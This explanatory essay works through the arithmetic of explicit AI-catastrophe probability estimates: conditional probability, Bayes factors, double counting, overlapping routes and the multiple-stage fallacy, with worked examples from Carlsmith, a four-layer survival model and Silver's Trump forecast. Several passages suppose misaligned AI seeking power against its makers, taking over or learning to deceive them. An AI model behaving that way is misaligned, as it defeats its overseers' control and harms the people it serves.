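# Checking explicit probability estimates of AI risk for dependence, staging errors and double counting

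## The arithmetic of an explicit risk estimate

People who work on artificial intelligence often state a probability that it will end in catastrophe, usually called p(doom). According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), researchers, policymakers and industry leaders all use p(doom), though "doom" may mean human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization, and there is no standard method for estimating it. Some people state a hunch, while others assign a probability to each of several smaller claims and multiply them. Forecasters sometimes multiply probabilities in the same way to estimate when advanced AI will arrive.

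A much-discussed calculation of this kind comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who split the risk into six claims about the years up to 2070. The first is that people will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. The last is that humanity's loss of power to such systems would be an existential catastrophe, which means, roughly, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gave the six claims 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, and the product is about 5%. (In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%.)

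Whether 5% was a good estimate depends mostly on facts about AI, but also on whether those six numbers can validly be multiplied together. A reader needs very little probability theory to check the latter.

### Credence and conditional probability

Each of Carlsmith's percentages is a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim on the evidence they have. The percentages are not frequencies, because nobody has a record of past civilizations that built advanced AI. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the term, someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it.

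Credences have to obey the rules of probability, and the traditional argument for this is about betting. Someone with a credence of 75% in a claim and 30% in its negation will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She will spend $105 and collect $100 whatever happens, so she is certain to lose $5 because her two credences add up to more than 1. The argument isn't airtight, since someone who hates gambling might refuse both tickets.

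A conditional probability, written P(B|A), is the probability of B given that A has happened. By definition it is P(A and B) divided by P(A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates it with American deaths in 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million people died, so a randomly chosen American had a 0.9% chance of dying that year. Some 16.6 million were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of those died, so the probability of dying given that a person was 75 or older was 8.2%. Swapping the two events gives the probability that a person was 75 or older given that they died, which was 57%.

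### The chain rule

Multiply both sides of that definition by P(A) and it becomes P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains this as a fraction of a fraction: A holds in some share of the possibilities, and B holds in some share of those. A third event adds a third factor:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of events. An appendix to Carlsmith's report has a three-claim version of his argument that shows it at work:

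- A: by 2070, building the powerful planning systems described above will be possible and financially feasible. 65%.
- B, given A: it will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway. 35%.
- C, given A and B: systems that seek power in this way will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. 20%.

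Out of 10,000 possible futures, A would be true in 6,500. B would also be true in 35% of those, which leaves 2,275, and C would be true in 20% of the remainder, which leaves 455. The probability of all three is therefore 4.55%, or about 5%. The 20% is Carlsmith's credence that AI will disempower humanity given that the systems exist and that the safe kind is much harder to build, not his overall credence in that outcome.

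The chain rule is always true. It doesn't require A, B and C to be independent or to happen in any particular order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) describes its equations as "probability identities, requiring no independence assumption and supplying no numerical estimate". If a correctly written product gives a bad answer, the error is in the numbers someone put into it.

A criminal trial shows how large the error can be when dependent events are treated as independent. In 1999 an English court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons. Her defence was that both had died of sudden infant death syndrome, and the prosecution answered that the chance of two such deaths in one family was 1 in 73 million. Stanford University's *Common mistakes in conditional probability*, a set of lecture notes, explains that the prosecution got this figure by squaring the chance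 of one such death, about 1 in 8,500. But the second factor should have been the chance of such a death in a family that had already had one. The lecture notes put the true chance of two deaths nearer 2.7 in a million, roughly 200 times the prosecution's figure, which implies a second factor of about 1 in 44.

Making this mistake at every step of a long argument can produce almost any low probability. The mistake is a large part of what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone reaches a low probability by splitting an outcome into many stages and assigning each one too low a probability.

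### Odds and the Bayes factor

Weighing evidence for a single claim takes a different formula, which uses odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a claim with a probability of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* points out that odds of 3 therefore mean a probability of 3/4, not 300%.

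The Bayes factor of a piece of evidence is how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a researcher has a credence of 20% that advanced AI will be very hard to align with human intentions. She then reads about an experiment. If the claim is true, she would have expected a result like this one with probability 60%, and if it is false, with probability 20%. The Bayes factor is 3. The odds form of Bayes' theorem is

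odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

so her odds go from 1/4 to 3/4, and her credence to 3/7, or about 43%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 cases like hers the claim is true in 20, and 12 of those produce the result. It is false in 80, and 16 of those produce the result. That makes 28 cases with the result, and in 12 of them the claim is true.

The factor applies to the odds, not the probability. Multiplying the probability directly would take 20% to 60% with a factor of 3, and 60% to an impossible 120% with a factor of 2. Applied to the odds, the factor of 2 raises 60% (odds of 1.5) to 75% (odds of 3). Evidence also multiplies the probability by some number, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that number is a different ratio, which compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it was overall.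 This ratio depends on the starting credence. It is about 2.1 in the researcher's case and 1.25 in the case that starts at 60%. For small probabilities, multiplying directly gives nearly the right answer. A factor of 3 takes 1% to 2.9%, and the shortcut gives 3%. Someone could therefore use the shortcut on rare risks for years without noticing the error, then get a badly wrong answer for a p(doom) of 40%.

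For the Clark case, the Stanford notes compare the 2.7 in a million chance of two natural deaths with a 0.37 in a million chance that a mother murders two of her children. If those are the only two explanations, the odds of innocence are about 7 to 1, a probability of 88%. Replacing the 2.7 in a million with the squared figure of 1 in 73 million lowers the probability of innocence to about 4%.

Many writers prefer to take the logarithm of the odds, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a traveller expects either Andrew or Betty to collect her from the airport and thinks the two are equally likely. The odds on Betty are 1, and the base-2 logarithm of 1 is 0, so she starts at 0 bits. She sees a blue car, which is half as likely if Betty is driving, so she subtracts 1 bit. The driver honks, which is four times as likely with Betty,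 so she adds 2 bits. The car was already waiting when she came out, which is twice as likely with Betty, so she adds 1 bit. The total is +2 bits, which is odds of 4, or an 80% probability that the driver is Betty.

On this scale, evidence of a given strength always moves a belief by the same distance, whereas in percentages the distance depends on the starting point. Five successive doublings of the odds, each worth one bit, take a credence from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. Double counting means letting the same information move an estimate more than once, which on this scale amounts to adding the same bits twice.

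### When Bayes factors may be multiplied

The airport sum is valid only because Arbital stipulates that the three clues have nothing to do with one another, so that Betty is no likelier to be late when she has the blue car. The exact condition is conditional independence: once the truth of the claim is fixed, learning one piece of evidence tells you nothing about another. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, for a claim A and two reports E1 and E2,

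P(E2|E1, A) = P(E2|A) and P(E2|E1, not A) = P(E2|not A)

Both halves have to hold.

Suppose two witnesses report a claim that has a prior probability of 20%. Each witness, considered alone, would report the claim with probability 60% if it is true and 20% if it is false, so each report has a Bayes factor of 3. If both saw the event for themselves and never spoke to each other, the odds rise from 1/4 to 3/4 after the first report and to 9/4 after the second, or a probability of 69%.

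Now suppose that the second witness saw nothing and repeats whatever the first one says. Once the first witness has reported, the second report is certain to follow whether the claim is true or false, so its Bayes factor is 1 and the credence stays at 43%. Anyone who multiplies by 3 twice will still get 69%. This mistake is easy to make because the second report does have a Bayes factor of 3 on its own, and someone who heard only that witness would be right to arrive at 43%. It is also easy because two people say the same thing in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the reports alone whether they are independent.

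Conditionally independent reports can still be correlated. Before anyone speaks, the chance that the second honest witness will report the claim is 28%. After the first has reported it, the chance rises to 37%, but only because the claim has become more credible. If you already knew whether the claim was true, the first report would not change what you expected of the second. Philosophers say that the truth of the claim "screens off" one report from the other.

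Agreement between reports adds no support beyond what multiplying their Bayes factors gives. The philosophers C. I. Lewis and Laurence BonJour disagreed about whether reports that are worthless individually can become credible by matching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erik Olsson settled the formal version of the question in 2002. If the reports are conditionally independent, they can't, because any number of Bayes factors of 1 multiply to 1.

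Pieces of evidence about AI usually overlap in part. For example, two experts may have read some of the same papers, or two experiments may have used the same model. The second Bayes factor then has to be calculated given the first piece of evidence, which requires some account of what the two share. People often multiply the Bayes factors without this adjustment, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule* warns readers to notice when they are making this "naive Bayes assumption".

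### Stage products and evidence products

Carlsmith's calculation is a stage product, which multiplies the probabilities of successive stages. A stage is an event that an estimate treats as required for the outcome. No probability can exceed 1, so adding a stage can never raise the total. The product is too low if one stage happening makes the next more likely and the author ignores this. It also underestimates the probability of the outcome if the outcome can happen without one of the stages.

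The researcher with the experiment was computing an evidence product, which multiplies the prior odds by a Bayes factor for each piece of evidence. Each factor can raise or lower the odds, depending on whether it is above or below 1. Counting a repeat of earlier evidence as independent therefore makes p(doom) too high if that evidence is alarming and too low if it is reassuring.

Multiplying stage probabilities can also overstate the risk. Someone might argue that humanity survives only if three safeguards all work, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that the probability of survival is 51% and of doom 49%. If the safeguards tend to work or fail together, 49% is too high. The same error, treating correlated stages as independent, makes p(doom) too low when the stages are steps towards doom.

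Many real estimates contain both kinds of product. In Carlsmith's short version, the 35% for the second claim is a factor in a stage product, but another author could have reached that figure by updating a prior on experimental results. Any error in the evidence would then carry over into the stage product.

### Why people write the numbers out

Carlsmith says he offers numbers mostly to communicate his best guesses and for the sake of "facilitating productive disagreement", and he invites readers with different forecasts to substitute their own. In the three-claim version, a reader who accepts the first two numbers but puts the third at 80% gets 18%. She and Carlsmith then know that they agree about when the systems will arrive and how hard it will be to make them safe, and that the whole gap between 5% and 18% concerns what happens after deployment. The two totals alone would not have shown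 them where they disagreed. Separate estimates also help explain one person's change of mind. Carlsmith's note of May 2022 gives only a new total, so readers can't tell which of the six claims he had come to think more likely.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, recommends breaking problems into parts for much the same reason. In Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, he advises, "Expose and examine your assumptions," arguing that it is better to find errors quickly than to hide them in vague language.

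One drawback of writing out the product is that it looks more objective than it is. *Bayes’ rule*, a University of Dundee text for forensic scientists, explains that the rule removes subjectivity from how a probability should change, but not from the probabilities themselves. Carlsmith's total ran from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for his premises. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord, a philosopher, asking readers to take only "the right order of magnitude" from the table of such estimates in his book *The Precipice*. Another drawback is that a reader who substitutes her own numbers still inherits the author's list of stages, and the error may be in that list.

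But a bare hunch doesn't escape any of this. As Carlsmith points out, an argument with few premises, or none, can hide how many things have to be true at once. Someone with a hunch may have counted the same fact twice or skipped a route to the outcome, and nobody, including its owner, can find out. With an explicit estimate, high or low, they can, and the checks go in this order:

1. Pin down the outcome and the deadline, and list every route to the outcome.
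2. Confirm that the probability of each stage supposes that the earlier stages have happened.
3. Find the assumptions that several stages share, and measure how much they move the total.
4. Where pieces of evidence have a common source, combine them at their joint weight.
5. Look for any fact that has entered the estimate twice.
6. Where several people or language models supply the probabilities, test each set for consistency, and test whether their agreement is one error repeated.

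## Defining the outcome and listing every route to it

A p(doom) figure is the probability of some outcome by some date, and people who quote one often leave out both. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had given 25% the year before. The two estimates could both be right, because Amodei's is the chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which includes much besides extinction and has no deadline.

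So the first check on an estimate is to write down what it is an estimate of, and then every way of getting there.

### The outcome and the deadline

The table compares some current figures. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the figures from a forecasting tournament and also lists guesses by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The survey figures come from AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its polls of AI researchers. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests.

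| Who | Probability | Outcome | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction | none reported |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported |
| Tournament experts (median) | 12% | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 |
| Tournament experts (median) | 3% | human extinction | 2100 |
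| Superforecasters (median) | 2% | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.4% | human extinction | 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years in one version |
| Christiano | 20% | most humans die | ten years after people build AI that makes human labour obsolete |
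| Christiano | 22% | AI takeover | none reported |

The tournament is the most useful comparison because the same groups answered both questions. The experts' median probability of extinction was a quarter of their median for the death of a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters' was a fifth. Comparing the experts' 12% for the death of a tenth of humanity with the superforecasters' 0.4% for extinction gives a thirtyfold difference, but a factor of five of that comes from the change of question.

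AI takeover and extinction are also different outcomes. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that misaligned AIs that seized control would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. It mentions that different people might put the chance of extinction, given a takeover, at 10% or 90%. For someone who puts the chance of takeover at 20%, those figures imply a 2% or 18% chance of extinction by that route.

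If every future that counts as outcome X also counts as outcome Y, then Y is at least as probable as X. Similarly, an outcome is at least as likely to happen by a later deadline as by an earlier one. AI Impacts relies on this when it reasons that a 5% chance within 100 years means at least a 5% chance over all time. Going from a broad outcome to a narrow one, or from a late deadline to an early one, requires estimating a conditional probability.

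Christiano's 20% also covers a period that starts only when somebody builds the AI. If the figure is conditional on that happening, a person who accepts it and thinks there is a 50% chance that such AI will exist by 2040 should put at least a 10% chance on most humans dying by 2050.

### Which stages the outcome requires

Once the outcome is defined, the next step is to redraw the calculation as a tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes two methods that safety engineers use. Fault tree analysis starts from a failure and works back to its possible causes, while event tree analysis starts from an initial event, such as a loss of coolant in a nuclear reactor, and works forward to its possible consequences. A stage product is a single branch of an event tree. It gives the estimated probability of reaching the end of that branch and leaves out the other branches.

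For each stage, ask whether the outcome could still happen by the deadline if that stage didn't. If it could, the stage is only one way through. Take an invented estimate that most of humanity will permanently lose control of its future by 2070:

- People build AI powerful enough to take over. 60%.
- Given that, the AI seeks power against its makers' wishes. 30%.
- Given both, it succeeds. 40%.

The product is 7.2%. The first stage seems to be required, at least if control can only be lost to a powerful AI or to someone who has one. The second isn't required, because a small group of people could use an obedient AI to seize power. Suppose such a group has a 10% chance of succeeding whenever the AI hasn't already taken over. This adds two branches. In the first, the AI never seeks power and the group succeeds, which has a probability of 60% × 70% × 10%, or 4.2%. In the second, the AI tries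 and fails, and the group then succeeds, which adds 60% × 30% × 60% × 10%, or 1.1%. The total is 12.5%, even though none of the three original estimates was wrong.

The author could instead keep the 7.2% and rename the outcome "takeover by a misaligned AI". That is a reasonable outcome to estimate (Carlsmith's premises are about power-seeking AI in roughly this way), as long as nobody quotes the figure as the chance of any kind of AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad paths that experts worry about, people weaponizing AI and people losing control of it, and a product of probabilities for one path leaves out the other.

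### Routes that overlap

Adding the three branches was valid because no two of them can happen together, but most lists of dangers include some that can. Suppose someone lists five routes to catastrophe (engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, war, a coup, a rogue AI) and gives each 20%. Adding them gives 100%, which is right only if they are mutually exclusive. If they are independent, the chance of escaping all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one is about 67%. If they always occur together, because one failure causes all of them, the chance of at least one is 20%.

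The chance that at least one route occurs lies between the largest single probability and the sum of the probabilities. With Christiano's figures, for example, the chance that an AI takeover happens, most humans die, or both is between 22% and 42%, depending on how likely the two are to happen together.

People seldom write such sums down. They say that "the case for doom is disjunctive", meaning that any one of many routes would be enough, and leave the listener to assume that the total must be high. This can be the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a true chance of 2%. The chance of at least one is 18%. Someone who gives each route 5%, which looks just as modest, gets 40%. A catastrophe may really have many routes, so the remark isn't a fallacy in itself. It misleads when the probability given to each route is a bit too high or when the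 listener ignores the overlap between routes.

An estimator can add overlapping routes correctly by putting them in some order and estimating the probability of each one, assuming none of the earlier ones has happened. Subtracting each estimate from one and multiplying the results then gives the probability that none of the routes happens. The order doesn't affect the true answer, though some orders make the estimating easier.

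### A model with four layers of safety

The same arithmetic works for routes to survival. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), describe four:

1. **Technical Plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. **Cultural Plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
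4. **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Doom happens if all four fail. Writing T, C, A and O for the success of each layer,

P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

This is the chain rule, so the layers don't need to be independent. If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

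That figure isn't directly comparable to Hubinger's. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of human autonomy, but not AI merely holding political control. Their argument uses a time frame of a few thousand years, over which small risks accumulate. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to 1% over a decade and 95% over 3,000 years.

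The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. A strong optimist who gives every layer a 90% chance of working gets a 0.01% chance of destruction, and a pessimist who gives every layer 10% gets 66%. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. The preprint mistakenly applies that ratio to their chances of survival, which are 34% and 99.99% and differ by a factor of about three. It also gives a range of 24% to 81% for someone who puts each layer between 5% and 25%. The lower end should be 32%, since 24% is the result for five layers instead of four.

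Neither slip affects the main argument that p(doom) is hard to get below about 5%. Someone who puts 80% on one of the two plateaus still has a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To end up below 5%, she must put more than 75% on Alignment or Oversight succeeding in that case, and Cappelen and colleagues argue that both face serious obstacles. A reader who doubts those obstacles can put her own numbers into the formula. Svarc disputes the inputs in *Defending Alignment*, arguing that a conflict of goals needn't end in destruction any more than it does between states. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter each other because their power is comparable, and humanity might be unable to deter a superintelligent AI.

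### Splitting a layer in two

Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that 6.25% is too low even for someone who has no idea whether any layer will work. The best way to oversee powerful AI will probably involve other AI, so he splits Oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI (O1) and methods that don't (O2). He assumes that O1 is certain to work if Alignment succeeds and can't work if Alignment fails. He is indifferent between O1 and O2, so he gives each of them half of Oversight's 50%. If Alignment fails, only O2's 25% remains, so Oversight fails with a probability of 75%. The probability of doom is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%.

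He then adds a third kind of oversight, which works by banning the research. Only a third of the 50% now survives the failure of the earlier layers, and doom rises to 10.4%. (Grossi calls the first change roughly a 33% increase. Going from 6.25% to 9.375% is an increase of 50%.)

The 25% doesn't follow from Grossi's definitions. In the model, the 50% for Oversight is conditional on Alignment having failed, so it already excludes every method that needs aligned AI. Grossi himself notes that O2 is what the original model calls Oversight, which means the 50% never included the O1 he removes from it.

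We also can't read his 50% as the overall chance that some kind of oversight works, whether or not Alignment does. In 100 futures with no plateau, Alignment succeeds in 50, and by stipulation O1 works in exactly those 50. If O1 and O2 each make up half of Oversight, O2 must work in the other 50, where Alignment fails. Oversight would then save humanity every time Alignment failed, and the probability of doom would be zero.

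Part of the objection still holds, and it is useful for setting the fourth number. If the most promising tools for oversight all need an AI that people can trust, then 50% is a high estimate for a world where alignment has failed, and 25% might be sensible. But choosing 25% requires a judgement about the tools, which nobody can make by treating two labels as equally likely.

### Routes that nobody has listed

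Any list may be incomplete. One remedy is a catch-all hypothesis, an entry for every possibility not yet listed. Grossi adds one to the survival model, giving "other survival stories" a 50% chance of working after the four layers fail, which halves the probability of doom to 3.1%. If the catch-all turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the model has eight layers and the probability falls to 0.39%. He concludes that nobody can give the catch-all a sensible number or even a range, and that the same is probably true of p(doom).

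The drop from 3.1% to 0.39% is avoidable. Someone who meant the 50% for the catch-all as a whole should share it among the four stories when she discovers them. If they are all equally effective, each gets about 16%, conditional on the earlier ones failing, and the total stays at 3.1%. Discovering the stories might reasonably change her mind about the 50%, but the number of stories alone shouldn't. Grossi is right in his deeper complaint that she had no grounds for the 50%. The same careless default could also raise an estimate. If the stages multiply to 5% and there is a 50% chance that some unlisted route leads to catastrophe anyway, the total becomes 52.5%.

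Leonard Dung, in a commentary on the model, argues that defining a catch-all doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have no concrete idea of. He treats a list of survival stories as giving an upper bound on p(doom), since humanity might survive in some way not on the list, and a list of destruction stories as giving a lower bound. If a person's lower bound is above her upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong. This test is quick and useful, provided that both bounds are for the same outcome and deadline and she remembers that each is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it.

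Dung's example of a missing survival story is a world where many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned, hold each other back, possibly without any human oversight. One could stretch the definition of Oversight to include this, but Dung points out that the risk estimate is still too high if nobody considered the scenario when choosing the number. Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add it as a fifth story. Giving it a 20% probability would lower their estimate from 6.25% to 5%. They accept that their model gives an upper bound in principle, but doubt that the true figure is much lower. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for skipping it, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but it would be strange if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. This is less convincing for superintelligence,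 because we don't have the long experience with it that tells us why people miss parties.

Including a missing route can also raise the figure. Kate Vredenburgh argues that a plateau might not protect humanity, because many modest AI systems spread through the economy, politics and the military could gradually weaken institutions until a shock brought them down, as happens to banks before a financial crisis. She would also count a future in which people survive but with terribly low wellbeing as an existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply to the first point that if AI systems could cause extinction over hundreds of years, there is no Technical Plateau. This saves the formula but makes Technical Plateau a harder condition to meet, so anyone who gave it 50% with only superintelligence in mind needs to lower the number.

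A sceptic can go further and argue that any probability of an unprecedented catastrophe depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Astronomers who start with different guesses about an asteroid's chance of impact converge because they agree on the mechanics and every observation of its orbit bears on the answer. People who disagree about AI have different mechanisms in mind. One thinks about systems that learn to deceive their makers, and another thinks about institutions that adapt to new technology. If both views predict the same present-day observations, the Bayes factor between them is 1 and the evidence can't favour either. Each person's estimate then depends on their prior, which depends on the scenarios they found natural to list. Also, no finite stretch of history can confirm that a loss of control is "permanent".

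I think the argument's weak point is its claim that both views predict the same things. They plausibly disagree about how AI systems behave under test and how companies behave under competition, so evidence on those questions can distinguish between them. That is a reason to agree in advance on some observable events that would come before a catastrophe, and on which way each would move the estimate.

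### Allowing for a wrong model

Even after a careful search for missing routes, the argument behind an estimate may be wrong in a way its author can't see. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the supposition that the argument is sound. The probability anyone actually wants is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

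Their example is a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw.

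Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors. They divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. In a stage product, the theory is the background view of how AI develops, the model is the list of stages, and the calculation is the multiplication. The calculation is the easiest to check, but it still needs checking, as the 24% and 33% above show.

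In one well-known forecast of the arrival of advanced AI, the stage probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The table shows how much of that figure remains under different allowances.

| Chance that the argument is sound | 5% if unsound | 20% if unsound | 50% if unsound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 5.4% |
| 70% | 1.8% | 6.3% | 15.3% |

The middle entry is 0.4% × 90% + 20% × 10%, or 2.4%. To stay below 1% with a fallback of 20%, a person has to be about 97% sure that the argument is sound, including both its list of stages and its numbers. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives a shortcut: an argument trusted at 99% can lower a probability by at most a factor of 100, however small the probability it arrives at. At 90% trust the limit is a factor of ten, so a person who would otherwise say 20% can't go below 2%.

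The fallback figure should be the probability the person would give based on everything she knows apart from this argument. It shouldn't be 50% just because she has no model left. If she already raised the probabilities of the individual stages to allow for her own mistakes, applying the full allowance again counts the same doubt twice.

Very high estimates also need adjusting for the chance that the argument is flawed. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99%, according to Axios. Even if an argument made doom certain, someone with a fallback of 50% would have to put the chance of a flaw at 1 in 5,000 or less to reach 99.99%. With a more believable 10% chance of a flaw, their estimate would be 95%. Estimates in the middle of the range move less if the fallback is close to them. With a 10% chance of a flaw and a fallback of 10%, the four-layer model's 6.25% becomes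 6.6%.

A second argument can reduce the allowance if its possible flaws are independent of those in the first. If two arguments each support an estimate of 0.4% and each has a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 1%. With a fallback estimate of 20%, adding the second argument lowers the overall estimate from 2.4% to 0.6%. But if both arguments leave out the same route, the second doesn't protect against that mistake.

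## Checking that each stage is conditional on the earlier ones

Once every route is written down, the probability given to each stage must be conditional on the earlier stages of that route having happened. People who know this rule still break it, and the best-known example comes from an American election.

### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". It listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination for president: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, or roughly 2%.

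By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. On Silver's numbers, his chance of passing the last two was 50% × 50%, or 25%. But prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put it at 74%, as Yudkowsky pointed out at the time.

Trump's nomination doesn't by itself show that 2% was too low. Things with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, and Yudkowsky allows that a low estimate might have been reasonable in August. *Did data journalism lose*, a post critical of Silver on a Princeton election blog, also concedes that in July 2015 Trump might have been just another candidate whose support would soon fade.

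The 74% is better evidence about the last two stages than about the total. If we keep Silver's first four numbers and replace the last two with the markets' figure, the estimate becomes 6.25% × 74%, or 4.6%, which is three times the original and still low. The 74% also isn't quite the number Silver needed, because bettors in March knew how widely Trump had won and who was left to beat, whereas in August Silver would have had to average over all the ways Trump might get that far.

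Silver did raise his estimate as the race went on. Morris (2016) reports, in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, that he was giving Trump 12 or 13% in early January. Iowa hadn't voted yet, so at least four stages remained, and a 50% chance at each would give only 6%. In his post-mortem that May, Silver said the biggest problem with his early figures was that they were "subjective odds" and didn't come from a statistical model. He also suggested that he should have started at 10 to 12%. A reader's comment under Wang (2016), *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, explains how he got that range. None of the six or eight earlier candidates whom Silver thought comparable had won. If all success rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the next such candidate would have a 1 in 8 or 1 in 10 chance. Wang is unimpressed by the revision,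 which he considers high enough to reduce Silver's embarrassment but low enough to keep his credibility. He doubts that anyone would have read about it if Trump had lost.

### Why the product comes out too low

The main part of Yudkowsky's three-part diagnosis is that people multiply unconditional probabilities. He suspects that Silver, in giving Trump 50% for the delegate stage, was picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, not a Trump who had already beaten most of the field.

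Suppose that in August someone thinks there is a 20% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with a probability of 90%, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one, who would pass each with a probability of 40%. The chance that he passes any given stage is then 20% × 90% + 80% × 40% = 50%. But each stage he passes is evidence that he is strong.

| Stage | Chance of passing, considered alone | Credence that he is strong, given the earlier stages | Chance of passing, given the earlier stages |
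| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 56% | 68% |
| 4 | 50% | 74% | 77% |
| 5 | 50% | 87% | 83% |
| 6 | 50% | 94% | 87% |
| Product | 1.6% | | 11% |

After four stages, his chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the markets' figure. The inputs are invented, and others would fit as well. Still, someone who held these beliefs should have said 11% in August, not 1.6%, even though 50% was the right answer for each stage on its own.

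People can know that each stage's probability should be conditional on the earlier stages and still fail to estimate it that way. Yudkowsky thinks that people who try to imagine Trump winning four stages change their minds much less than people who watch him do it. Someone who would be astonished to see the first four stages happen needs to ask what could have explained them, because the explanation will usually affect the probability of the fifth.

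Conditioning on earlier stages can lower an estimate as well as raise it. If an AI company has found three dangerous faults in its systems, each only after it had done some damage, that record should lower the estimated probability that the company will catch a fourth before it does damage.

Second, people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. For the last two stages to multiply to about 74%, Trump needed roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention. Yudkowsky remarks that without a market to back them up, those numbers would have sounded overconfident, especially to people who have read that events assigned a 90% probability often happen less than 90% of the time.

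The error grows with the number of stages. Suppose an event has a true probability of 90% and someone splits it into 24 stages. If they give each stage a confident-sounding 95%, the product is 29%. To get back to 90%, the stages have to average 99.6%, which few people will assign to anything about the future. The total therefore depends heavily on how many stages the author uses. At 95% each, 12 stages give 54% and 6 give 74%. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

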